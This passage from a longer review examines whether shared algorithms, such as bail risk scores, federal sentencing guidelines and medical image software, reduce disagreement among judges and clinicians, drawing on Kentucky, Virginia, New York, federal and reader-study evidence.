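Sentencing in Virginia is slower and happens on paper. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, explain that a probation officer or prosecutor fills in worksheets after conviction. These give a sentencing range under the state's voluntary guidelines. They also give a risk score for people who face jail or prison for a drug, theft or fraud offence and have no violent record. Virginia adopted the score statewide in 2002 to divert the lowest-risk quarter of these offenders to probation or, for those facing prison,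 a shorter jail term. The cover sheet shows the guideline range and, just below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which is ticked if the score is under the cutoff. A judge who wants the score itself has to look through the later pages.

Prosecutors and defence lawyers also have the score when they negotiate pleas, and almost nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas. Some of the apparent differences between Virginia's judges are therefore probably differences between prosecutors.

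### How far apart judges remain

The Kentucky law left wide gaps between judges. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief for the American Constitution Society, report that the median judge released only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Some judges released more than 70 percent this way, and others almost none. In Virginia, the strictest judges diverted about 20 percent of low-risk offenders, the median judge about 40 percent, and the most lenient almost 70 percent.

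Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found a similar spread in bail decisions (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*). When the tool recommended release, 15 percent of judges followed it less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time. Judges with high adherence released over three times as many defendants as judges with low adherence, with no difference in reoffending. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped predict adherence, but half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers observed about the judges.

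If two judges see comparable defendants, and one follows 40 percent of release recommendations while the other follows 70 percent, they must disagree about at least 30 percent of the defendants recommended for release. If the court applied the recommendations automatically, the figure would be zero.

Raw rates like these exaggerate the differences between judges somewhat. A judge who would divert 40 percent of offenders in the long run could record anything from 26 to 54 percent over 50 cases by chance. Judges in different counties also see different defendants, and a Virginia judge may have no local treatment programme to send people to. Still, chance and local differences are unlikely to explain rates that range from almost zero to more than 70 percent. Differences also persist when researchers adjust for differences between cases. Law360's *Study Shows NYC Judges Who Are More Likely To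 Incarcerate* describes an analysis of over 48,000 New York City cases from 2020 to mid-2022, when the city's judges had a risk score. After controlling for 16 factors, the researchers found that 14 judges were substantially more likely than their colleagues to detain people.

New York's tool scores each defendant from 0 to 25 on how likely they are to return to court. It then recommends release without conditions, recommends against it, or advises the judge to consider all options. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended unconditional release for 88 percent of defendants. Judges followed that advice in 83 percent of misdemeanour cases, 51 percent of nonviolent felony cases and 30 percent of violent felony cases.

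Judges can agree with one another while disagreeing with the tool. In violent felony cases, judges in all five of the city's boroughs followed release recommendations at similarly low rates, from 27 to 33 percent. They followed them more often overall in nonviolent felony cases, but the rates varied more, from about 40 percent in Manhattan and Staten Island to 72 percent in the Bronx. These are borough averages, so they may hide large differences between judges in the same courthouse.

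Bronx judges were more lenient whichever way the tool's recommendation went, so the Bronx figure doesn't show that they trust the tool more. They released about a third of the nonviolent felony defendants whom the tool advised against releasing, compared with 3 to 9 percent in the other boroughs. The results from Kentucky, Virginia and RAND have the same problem, because they all measure adherence to recommendations for leniency. A lenient judge will score highly on that measure without ever looking at the recommendation, so much of the variation in "adherence" may be level noise, meaning differences in how lenient judges are overall. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether judges consulted the tool at all.

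### Did judges move closer together?

Judges who vary widely after a risk score is adopted may have varied just as much, or more, before. Suppose three judges grant release without money bail in 20, 40 and 60 percent of cases, and a new recommendation raises the average by 15 percentage points. Whether their rates move closer together or further apart depends on which judges respond to it.

| | Before | All respond equally | Strict judges respond most | Lenient judges respond most |
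|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 20% | 35% | 50% | 20% |
| Judge B | 40% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Judge C | 60% | 75% | 60% | 90% |
| Range | 40 points | 40 points | 10 points | 70 points |

In general,

variance after = variance before + variance of responses + 2 × covariance of starting rate and response

When judges respond by different amounts, the second term increases the spread. The spread shrinks only if stricter judges respond so much more than lenient ones that the covariance is strongly negative. There is some reason to expect this, because a judge who already releases nearly everyone can release few more people.

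There is weak evidence about the covariance from Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how sharply each judge's sentences changed at the cutoff for a diversion recommendation, and found no robust relationship between that response and the judge's severity. If the two are in fact unrelated, differences in responsiveness would tend to make diversion rates for low-risk offenders vary more from judge to judge. But the estimates for individual judges are noisy, and a response at the cutoff is not the same as a change in a judge's overall rate.

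All these comparisons also concern average rates, so they capture only level noise. A score might instead reduce pattern noise by getting judges to rank defendants in the same order, and there is plenty of room for improvement. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, describes a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues applied an algorithm they had built to past bail decisions. Judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. The additional defendants jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of risk, not just from the next most dangerous. If a score persuaded strict and lenient judges to start with the same high-risk defendants, they would agree about more individuals even if the gap between their detention rates stayed the same.

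Some studies compare decisions with and without a score, but their published results are mostly averages. One randomised trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based tool that dozens of American jurisdictions use before trial. According to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), giving judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Every judge may have ignored it, or some may have become harsher while others became more lenient. *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice* examines a large county in the southeastern United States and finds little sign that detention became shorter or nonfinancial release more common after the county adopted a tool. Judges were often more punitive than the tool recommended, but if they shared a preference for harsher conditions, they might have stayed as consistent as before.

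Recent work on individual judges has mostly described how they differ. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports separate statistical models of judges who set bail in misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas. A small formula could reproduce most of a judge's decisions, but the judges sometimes treated similar defendants very differently. This suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from stable differences between the judges' rules, since a formula could not capture passing moods. The paper does not show how a risk score would affect those differences.

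The cleanest test would give many judges the same case files, show the risk score to a random half of the judges, and compare how much the judges in each half differed on each file. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan did roughly this with practising judges and hypothetical cases. Stevenson and Doleac cite the experiment's finding that risk information widened the gap in sentences between poorer and richer defendants. That finding is about how judges treat two groups on average, so it doesn't show whether the scores made judges decide more alike.

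### What Kentucky's recommendation changed

Kentucky's 2011 law provides the best evidence on how judges respond to a recommendation. The law added a recommendation without changing how officers calculated each defendant's risk category, which judges already knew. If the recommendation mattered only as information about risk, adding it should have made no difference.

Albright tested this with more than 130,000 bail decisions. She compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation in June 2011, with high-risk defendants, who did not. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, from a starting rate of 31 percent.

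A second test looked at defendants close to the boundary between moderate and high risk. Judges treated those just below it more leniently even before the law, because they had a milder label and were less likely to have a felony record. The gap grew from 6.1 percentage points before the law to 13.7 after it. Albright attributes the additional 7.6 points to the recommendation, a large effect given that only 16 percent of defendants just above the boundary were getting lenient bail. But the law also required judges to consider the risk category, which some may not have done before. Albright estimates that judges had already heard it in about 81 percent of cases, and adjusting for this reduces the effect to 6.2 points.

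The effect on the number of people in jail was much smaller. Stevenson and Doleac report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent, then fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years. That share includes people who paid bail, so some of those who benefited from the law would otherwise have paid bail and been released anyway.

Judges also responded to the recommendation differently depending on the defendant's race. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk were about equally likely to get lenient bail. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. Among defendants with identical scores below the cutoff, white defendants were then more likely to get lenient bail.

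Most of this gap came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed the response to the law to vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants had responded less to the recommendation. Among 114 judges with enough cases to compare, a 10 percentage point higher share of Black defendants was associated with a response 4.1 points smaller. This relationship was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural, so racial composition may partly reflect other differences between rural and other counties.

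These results suggest that the recommendation made some judges' decisions differ more. Since Black and white defendants had fared about equally well before the law, judges with many Black defendants had probably been about as lenient as their colleagues, but afterward they were stricter. The gap also seems to have widened between the average judge and those who almost never released anyone without money bail. Before the law, the average rate of such releases was 31 percent, so these judges were at most 31 percentage points below it. The average then rose to around 46 percent, so if they stayed near zero, they fell further below it. However, other judges may have become more alike, and Albright does not report the overall spread before and after the law. Her data also cover less than three months before the law, so the starting point is uncertain.

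The result fits the theoretical prediction that advice divides people most when it is far from what they would have done anyway. Kentucky's legislature recommended lenient bail in about 90 percent of cases, while judges had been granting it in 32 percent. Albright calculates that the state would have matched existing practice by recommending lenient bail only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. A cutoff closer to 4 would have given judges less to disagree about, but it would also have defeated the legislature's aim of reducing the jail population.

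### Adherence over time

Virginia's judges paid most attention to the score when it was new. Offenders just under the cutoff, who received a diversion recommendation, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just over it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But when Stevenson and Doleac repeated the sentence-length analysis for successive two-year periods, they found the largest difference in the first period, a smaller one in the second, and none they could distinguish from zero in most later periods. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes the same decline in the published version of the study.

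Stevenson and Doleac suggest that training and novelty had drawn attention to the tool, or that judges tried it and didn't find it useful. If judges as a group lose interest, the spread in their decisions should gradually return to what it was without the score. The same judge might also treat two similar offenders differently if they were sentenced several years apart, because the judge had stopped looking at the score in between.

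Judges' adherence can rise in one place while it falls in another. Between 2021 and 2023, adherence to New York's release recommendations in violent felony cases fell from 38 to 27 percent in Queens but rose from 26 to 35 percent in Staten Island. Some boroughs therefore differed more in individual years than over the three years combined, for which Goh and colleagues found a narrow range.

### Why some judges follow the score and others don't

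Judges disagree about whether risk scores are useful. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of Virginia's judges said that they always or almost always considered the risk assessment in sentencing, while 38 percent said they relied mainly on their own experience. "I also don't go to psychics," one Virginia judge told researchers. In *Judging Risk*, the legal scholars Garrett and Monahan treat such inconsistent use as a general problem and ask why it is so common among officials. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, found that criminal court judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing risk tool. When every judge ignores a tool, their decisions remain as inconsistent as before.

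Other judges accept that risk matters but weigh the facts differently. Anwar and colleagues found that judges who departed from a release recommendation often put more weight on the defendant's record and the seriousness of the charge than the tool did. In New York, judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation for people with previous convictions or no current address, although the tool had already taken both into account, so the judges were in effect counting these facts twice. New York law may encourage this, because it tells judges to decide what will bring the defendant back to court but also lists factors to consider that the tool leaves out.

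Some departures from the score reflect values that many judges share. Virginia's tool adds points for youth because young people reoffend more, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive a diversion than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance with the tool would have raised the incarceration rate of young defendants by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, compared with the 4-point rise that followed its adoption. If every judge made the same allowance for youth, these overrides would lower adherence to the tool without making judges less consistent with one another.

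Judges' exposure to blame also matters. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they would suffer more for releasing someone who reoffended than for jailing someone who would not have. Albright builds this into a model of bail. As a simplified example, suppose that requiring bail is equally bad for a judge in every case, whether or not the defendant would have committed a crime, and that releasing someone who then commits one is five times as bad. The judge will release anyone whose risk is below 20 percent. If a recommendation makes a mistaken release half as bad for the judge, because the judge can blame the legislature, the threshold rises to 40 percent. A second judge, whose voters would not accept that excuse, stays at 20 percent. The two now disagree about everyone between 20 and 40 percent, even if they agree on each defendant's risk.

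Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may feel less protected by a recommendation, which would explain their weaker response, but she has no direct measure of how protected they feel. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders indirectly supports the idea of political cover. The tool could only recommend longer sentences, yet after the state adopted it, sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent relative to offences that the tools did not apply to. Stevenson and Doleac think that a low score gave judges a defence if a lenient sentence went wrong.

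How judges keep their jobs affects how much protection they need from blame for lenient decisions. Kentucky's judges face elections, and Virginia's depend on the legislature for reappointment. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges, jail populations fell steeply after a reform that included risk assessment. Stevenson and Doleac note that two successive governors supported that reform, so judges had less reason to fear looking lenient. But New Jersey changed much else about bail at the same time, and a fall in the jail population doesn't show whether its judges began to agree more.

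Small changes in presentation may also make a difference. *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment*, by the behavioural design group ideas42, argues that a clearer report can make judges more likely to use its recommendation. This might help with judges who overlook the recommendation, but it is less likely to persuade those who have read it and disagree.

Even judges who cite a risk score may not be basing their decisions on it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, who were under pressure to move quickly through crowded dockets, protect the public, impose the least restrictive conditions and withstand public scrutiny. In pretrial hearings, they cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive conditions that eased these pressures. A judge who uses scores this way may cite one defendant's high score as a reason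 for strict conditions and not mention another's low score. The court record would then show judges relying on the same tool, although each had decided for their own reasons.

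## What happened when binding sentencing guidelines became advisory?

Before 1987, American federal judges sentenced without a formula. The federal sentencing guidelines then largely bound them until 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Judges still had to calculate the recommended sentence, but they became much freer to reject it. Federal court records therefore cover judges deciding unaided, judges largely bound by a formula, which is somewhat closer to full automation, and judges who could easily override its recommendation.

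### A formula on a grid

Congress ordered the guidelines in 1984 because sentences seemed to depend heavily on the judge. Part of the evidence was a 1974 experiment in which the Federal Judicial Center gave 50 judges identical case reports. In one case the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the most lenient chose 3 years. Anderson, Kling and Stith recount this history in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), but note that a scholar who later helped reanalyse the data attributed much of the apparent disagreement to judges' different assumptions about how long the offender would serve before parole.

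A commission of judges and other appointees writes the guidelines by hand, and they work as a table. *Federal Sentencing Disparity* (Rhodes, Kling and colleagues, 2015) describes its 43 rows, which rank offences by seriousness, and its six columns, which rank offenders by criminal record. The judge starts from a score for the crime and adjusts it for facts such as the use of a weapon or the quantity of drugs. The adjusted score determines the row, and the cell where it meets the offender's column gives a recommended range. Except for the shortest sentences, the top of the range is at most 25 percent above the bottom, so a range that starts at 40 months can't go beyond 50.

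Even when the guidelines were binding, judges could depart from the range if the defendant had helped to prosecute someone else and the prosecutor asked for leniency. They could also depart if a case had unusual features that the guidelines didn't adequately cover, but they had to explain why, and an appeal court could reverse them. By the mid-1990s, judges departed for a defendant's help in nearly 20 percent of cases and for unusual features in another 10 to 12 percent. The binding guidelines were therefore closer to a recommendation that was difficult to override than to full automation.

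### What the binding guidelines achieved

Anderson and colleagues compared the average sentences of judges who were randomly assigned their cases. Their data cover 77,201 cases in 26 court offices between 1981 and 1993, and they used a statistical model to remove differences expected by chance.

They summarised the remaining differences between judges with a Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, calculated here as the average gap between two judges' mean sentences divided by twice the overall mean. It fell from 0.085 in 1986–87 to 0.054 in 1988–93. Doubling those figures shows that the expected gap between two typical judges fell from about 17 percent of the average sentence to about 11 percent.

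The gap shrank from 4.9 months to 3.9, a drop of a fifth, so which judge a defendant happened to get still mattered nearly as much as before. As a percentage of the average sentence, the gap fell by about a third, because the average rose from 29 to 35 months over the same period. Both averages count acquittals, dismissals and sentences without prison as zero.

The guidelines may not account for all of the improvement. In 1986 Congress also created long mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, which judges must impose regardless of what the guidelines recommend. Anderson and colleagues suspect that these laws contributed substantially, and they estimate that judges did not apply the guidelines to about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989. The improvement was also less clear when the researchers followed the same judges from 1986–87 to 1989–90, leaving out the transitional year of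 1988. The gap fell only from about 17 to 13 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

The amount of inconsistency before the guidelines is also less clear than it seems. At that time, parole officials used their own grid to decide when to release prisoners. They may have evened out many of the differences between judges, so the time people served could have been more consistent than the sentences judges imposed.

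### After Booker

In *Booker*, the Supreme Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges rather than juries were finding facts that increased the maximum sentence. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. In December 2007, *Gall* required appeals courts to defer to judges who sentence outside the range, and *Kimbrough* let judges depart from a guideline because they disagree with its policy.

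Two studies found that the judge's influence on the sentence roughly doubled after *Booker*. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang 2013) describes the earlier one, in which the legal scholar Ryan Scott examined 2,262 sentences by ten judges in Boston's federal courthouse. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average difference between lenient and harsh judges grew to more than two years. Some judges went below the guideline range about 16 percent of the time, as they had before *Booker*, while others increased their rate to as much as 53 percent. If the judges at those two extremes had comparable cases, they must have disagreed about whether to go below the range in at least 37 percent of cases.

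In Scott's study of ten Boston judges, the share of variation in sentences explained by the judge's identity rose from 1.4 percent before *Booker* to 8.0 percent after *Kimbrough* and *Gall*, in cases without a mandatory minimum. The sample is small, and Yang points out that the later estimate was not statistically significant. She also finds that inequality between judges grew more in Boston than in the average courthouse. Yang reports that *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) had found a fall on a similar measure under the binding guidelines, from 2.32 percent in 1984–85 to 1.24 percent in 1994–95.

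Yang's national study, published as *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang, 2014), links almost 400,000 defendants to their judges. The figures below come from the 2013 version, which uses 270,334 defendants from 163 courthouses that passed a test for random assignment. Yang estimated the effect of being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average, after adjusting for the offence and the defendant. The table also shows how much more often a judge one standard deviation more lenient went below the range without a request from the prosecutor.

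| Period | Extra months, all prison sentences | Extra months, no mandatory minimum | Extra below-range sentences, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 – April 2003: binding | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| May 2003 – January 2005: binding, with stricter appeals | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| January 2005 – November 2007: advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| December 2007 – September 2009: advisory, with looser appeals | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 |

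The doubling in the first column, from 2.6 to 5.3 months, is the study's best-known result. But about half of the increase came before *Booker*, when the guidelines were still binding and Congress had just told appeal courts to examine departures more strictly. Among cases without a mandatory minimum, the effect was almost as large just before *Booker* as in 2007–09. The data therefore give only moderate support to the claim that advisory guidelines made sentence lengths less consistent.

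The evidence on overrides is stronger. Differences between judges in how often they chose to sentence below the range were smallest when appeal courts were strictest, then more than doubled as the Supreme Court relaxed the rules. Sentence lengths need not have changed as much, since a sentence can be below the range by only a month or two.

Differences between judges continued to grow in later years. In *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices*, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) calculated how far each judge's sentences were, on average, from the bottom of the guideline range, then compared judges within 30 cities. The gap between the harshest and most lenient judges in a city averaged 18.2 percentage points in the first years after *Booker*, 23.7 after *Gall* and 27.6 in the most recent period. On a guideline minimum of 50 months, 27.6 points is about 14 months. The standard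 deviation between judges also rose, from 5.8 to 7.7 to 8.3, although the increase slowed after 2011. The Commission's data begin after the guidelines became advisory, so they can't show how much changed at that point.

### Were advisory guidelines better than none?

These studies mostly compare advisory guidelines with binding ones, and it is harder to say whether judges were more consistent with advisory guidelines than with none. If judges' average sentences follow a bell curve, two judges picked at random will differ on average by 1.13 standard deviations. Yang's final standard deviation of 5.3 months then implies an expected gap of about 6 months, compared with Anderson and colleagues' 4.9 months for 1986–87. But Yang counted only people sent to prison, while Anderson and colleagues included everyone whose sentence was zero, which lowers the average and the gap in months. The two figures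 therefore don't show that judges were less consistent after *Booker* than they had been without guidelines.

Some evidence suggests that the guidelines still influenced judges after they became advisory. Judges still had to calculate the guideline range first, which could anchor their decisions. Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never worked under binding guidelines, were about 5 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to go below the range when the prosecutor had not asked for it. She suggests that experienced judges were more attached to the guidelines. If so, some of the inconsistency in those years came from different habits among judges appointed before and after *Booker*, and could fade as the earlier appointees retire.

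It is hard to be sure that *Booker* caused any of these changes. The decision applied to every federal judge on the same day, so no group of judges kept binding guidelines for comparison. Rhodes and colleagues decline to estimate the decision's effect and warn that even data from before and after it would leave the cause in doubt. New judges joined the courts, and prosecutors could change how they charged defendants, either of which could also have affected sentences.

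### Where the discretion went

Anderson and colleagues give an example of how prosecutors affect consistency. One prosecutor might charge a defendant with an offence that carries a ten-year minimum, while another might charge the same defendant in a way that leads to five years. The sentence would vary by five years even if every judge applied the guidelines identically.

Prosecutors differed before 1987 too, but judges could compensate for those differences. Binding guidelines and mandatory minimums removed much of that power. They also gave more influence to probation officers, who advise the judge on how the guidelines apply, and to undercover agents, who can affect a sentence by deciding the quantity of drugs they buy. Judges could go below the guidelines for a defendant who had helped the prosecution only if the prosecutor asked, and in 1994 these reductions occurred in 8.5 percent of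 cases in Connecticut but 49.3 percent in eastern Pennsylvania. None of the studies measured the combined variation from judges, prosecutors and investigators, so the fall from 17 to 11 percent may overstate how much more consistent the whole system became.

Prosecutors kept some power over sentences after the guidelines became advisory. If courts assign cases at random and prosecutors charge without regard to the judge, mandatory minimums should be about equally common in every judge's cases. But Yang found that in 2000–03, the share of cases with a mandatory minimum was 2.3 percentage points higher for a judge one standard deviation above average, and by 2007–09 it was 3.5 points higher. She suggests that prosecutors took the judge into account, possibly by adding charges after they knew who had the case.

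It is less clear how much uneven charging contributed to the differences in sentence length. Yang notes that the estimated differences between judges fall by up to half when she leaves out cases with mandatory minimums, and infers that uneven charging is a major cause. But those cases also carry longer sentences, so the same percentage disagreement produces a larger gap in months. And if prosecutors seek mandatory minimums mainly before lenient judges, they may narrow the differences in final sentences and make the judges look more alike than they are.

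Yang objected to a Justice Department proposal to make the bottom of each guideline range binding again and leave the top advisory. One objection was that judges would no longer be able to offset a harsh charging decision, so differences between prosecutors would matter more. The Supreme Court later ruled out this approach on constitutional grounds.

### Disagreements that averages hide

The studies by Anderson and colleagues and Yang mainly measure level noise. Binding guidelines should also have reduced pattern noise, perhaps by more. In the 1979 survey of federal judges, a major source of disagreement was how seriously each judge took fraud compared with bank robbery. The guidelines settled that question for all judges by assigning each crime a score.

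*Kimbrough* then reopened questions of this type by letting judges reject policies such as the rule that treated a gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder. A judge who is more lenient than a colleague about crack but harsher about fraud can still have the same average sentence, so the true effect of *Booker* and the decisions that followed could be larger than the published figures suggest.

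### The case for discretion

Some judges objected to the kind of consistency the binding guidelines imposed. Anderson and colleagues report complaints that the rules were as arbitrary as the discretion they replaced, and that they ignored features of the offence or offender that matter to a just sentence. Critics gave the example of white-collar defendants, some of whom lose a career and a reputation as well as their liberty. Before the guidelines, judges could take those losses into account.

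Anderson and colleagues define disparity as variation caused by who makes the decision, and they separate it from the problem of treating different offenders alike. A formula that gives two very different offenders the same sentence produces no disparity in this sense, but it may still be unjust to one of them. Alschuler goes further in *Disparity* (2005), calling the guidelines both a normative and an empirical failure. In 1987, Stephen Trott, then a Justice Department official, urged the Commission to leave judges little discretion. He later became a judge, and in 1994 he wrote that "the cure is worse than the disease".

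Most judges seem to agree that the binding system went too far. In a 1996 survey, 73 percent of district judges said mandatory guidelines were unnecessary. By 2010, 75 percent thought the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and only 3 percent preferred the old one. Judges have an interest in keeping their discretion, but they also see details of cases that the guidelines leave out. The surveys don't show whether different judges use those details in the same way.

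William Pryor, then the Commission's acting chair, called for a new mandatory system, partly because he believed advisory guidelines had widened racial disparities. *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018), a fact sheet defending judicial discretion, replies that the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences had fallen significantly since *Booker*. This dispute is mainly about bias, since judges could become less consistent with one another even as the average gap between the groups narrowed.

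Complexity is another complaint, and the Commission has started to simplify the formula. In April 2026 it approved amendments that delete 26 of the 298 adjustments for specific features of an offence, due to take effect on 1 November unless Congress intervenes (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026). The Commission chose these adjustments because courts rarely apply them, so removing them will probably do little for consistency. It deferred a proposal to cut the table of financial losses from sixteen steps to eight, which might have reduced disputes about the facts (Mondaq, *The Inflation Adjustment*, 2026).

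The Commission raised the thresholds in that table for inflation. The lowest goes from $6,500 to $9,000, so a fraud loss of $6,600 will no longer increase the offence level. Losses just above and just below $9,000 will still fall on different steps, although few people would think a difference of a few dollars deserves a different sentence. A judge with discretion can adjust for such jumps, but other judges may adjust differently or not at all.

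Judges also need to interpret the formula consistently. *What's At Stake As Justices Rethink Sentencing Commentary* (Ghose, O'Connell and Eriksen, 2026) describes *Beaird v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about whether courts must still defer to the Commission's commentary on its guidelines. If they don't have to, two courts could calculate different ranges from the same facts. *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* (Bantz, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 13 October the justices appeared sceptical of ending that deference.

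### What carries over to risk scores

Evidence from the sentencing guidelines applies more closely to algorithms that recommend a decision than to those that only produce a risk score. A guideline range specifies a sentence, much as Kentucky's law specified a type of bail, whereas a judge given only a risk score must still decide how much a 30 percent chance of rearrest should matter.

The range is also a legal norm, while the score is a prediction. When the guidelines were binding, a judge who ignored the range without a lawful reason was wrong regardless of how the offender later behaved. No later event could show that 46 months was the correct sentence for a fraud, but a score can be checked against outcomes. If half of the people with a predicted risk of 30 percent are rearrested, the score is inaccurate, and judges who override it may have good reason. Bringing judges closer to a guideline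 range promotes equal treatment under a rule that lawmakers chose, whereas closer agreement with an inaccurate score may only lead them to make the same mistake.

The history of the guidelines suggests that judges decide more consistently when overrides are harder to make. Federal judges had to justify departures to an appeal court, and the rates at which they sentenced below the range varied least when that court was strictest. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia could override the recommendations they received far more easily. A court that adopts a score and lets judges override it that easily should not expect the convergence that the binding federal guidelines produced.

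A risk score may also shift influence to the people who supply its inputs, as the guidelines did with prosecutors and probation officers. The effect is probably smaller where the score relies on recorded facts, such as the defendant's age and previous convictions, because lawyers can't bargain over these as they can over the quantity of drugs in a plea agreement. If the current charge counts towards the score, the prosecutor still controls part of the result.

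## Do clinicians agree more when they see the same algorithm's output?

Medicine has more direct evidence than the courts on whether a shared algorithm leads decision-makers to agree more, because researchers can show the same X-ray to many doctors. In a reader study, the same clinicians interpret the same images with and without an algorithm's output, so researchers can compare how much the clinicians disagree in each condition.

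Clinicians usually agree more when they see the same algorithm's output, but sometimes agreement doesn't improve at all, and sometimes it becomes almost complete. They sometimes agree because they have accepted the same mistake.

### What reader studies have found

A doctor who recognises an image from the first round may repeat the earlier answer, so researchers often leave a washout period of several weeks between rounds. Other researchers show the algorithm's output as soon as the doctor has finished an unaided reading. Some clinics use the software this way, but a doctor who has just settled on an answer may be reluctant to change it.

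One of the largest gains in agreement comes from breast cancer pathology. Pathologists stain a tumour sample for Ki67, a protein in dividing cells, and estimate the percentage of cancer cells that contain it. American and Canadian regulators have approved one drug for certain high-risk patients whose percentage is at least 20, so a disagreement near that threshold can change a patient's treatment. *AI improves accuracy, agreement and efficiency of pathologists for Ki67 assessments* (Dy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested software that marks each cell as stained or unstained and calculates the percentage.

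In *Effect of AI-assisted software on inter- and intra-observer variability*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) used software that estimates bone age from X-rays of children's hands and wrists. Bone age is an estimate of skeletal maturity that doctors use to diagnose growth disorders. The other two tools in the table below locate possible disease. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, Huo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used software that draws a box around suspected fractures in children under eight. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026) used a commercial program that marks and grades suspicious areas on prostate scans.

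Researchers often measure agreement on numerical estimates with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between cases. An ICC of 1 means that readers agree perfectly. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets where the studies report them.

| Task | Readers and cases | Measure | Without algorithm | With algorithm |
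|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ki67, above or below 20% | 90 pathologists, 10 samples | Kappa | 0.40 (0.40–0.41) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) |
| Ki67, exact percentage | 90 pathologists, 10 samples | ICC | 0.70 (0.52–0.89) | 0.92 (0.85–0.98) |
| Bone age, first round | 6 residents, 51 X-rays | ICC | 0.833 (0.767–0.890) | 0.977 (0.965–0.985) |
| Hip fracture | 5 doctors, 82 X-rays | Kappa | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Suspicion of prostate cancer | 6 readers, 100 patients | Kappa | 0.584 (0.552–0.617) | 0.573 (0.540–0.606) |

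The kappa intervals for Ki67 are implausibly narrow for a test with ten samples. They probably don't include the variation that would come from using ten different samples, so the wider ICC intervals are a better guide to the uncertainty.

The pathologists' Ki67 estimates did move closer together when they used the software. For a typical sample, the standard deviation fell from 4.4 percentage points to 2.3. Kappa makes the change look larger because it is based only on whether each estimate fell above or below a cutoff of 20 percent. In one sample, the standard deviation barely changed, from 4.1 to 3.8 points, but the average estimate rose from 19.6 to 32.3 percent. The share of pathologists who agreed on which side of the cutoff the sample belonged rose from 57 to 98 percent, mainly because the average was no longer close to the cutoff.

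The bone age study also measured occasion noise by having each resident read every X-ray again at least four weeks later. The ICC between a resident's two readings of the hand bones ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 without the software and from 0.96 to 0.99 with it. Using the software therefore made the residents more consistent over time as well as with one another.

The evidence on hip fractures is weaker. Huo and colleagues give no confidence intervals for kappa, and every doctor did the unaided round first, so practice may explain part of the gain in agreement. The article also reports two different sets of p-values for the same comparisons. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from the three less experienced doctors, which suggests that agreement rose because they caught up with the two senior radiologists.

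In the prostate study, readers saw the software's output immediately after their own reading and changed their rating in only 35 of 600 readings. So few changes could hardly have affected agreement much. Readers agreed least about when to use the middle category of the five-point scale, where kappa was 0.19 without the software and 0.13 with it.

### Measurements and opinions

Clinicians might agree more when the software gives a measurement they can copy, such as a percentage of cells, than when it gives an assessment they have to weigh, such as whether a shadow is cancer. All four studies fit this explanation, but several others are evidence against it.

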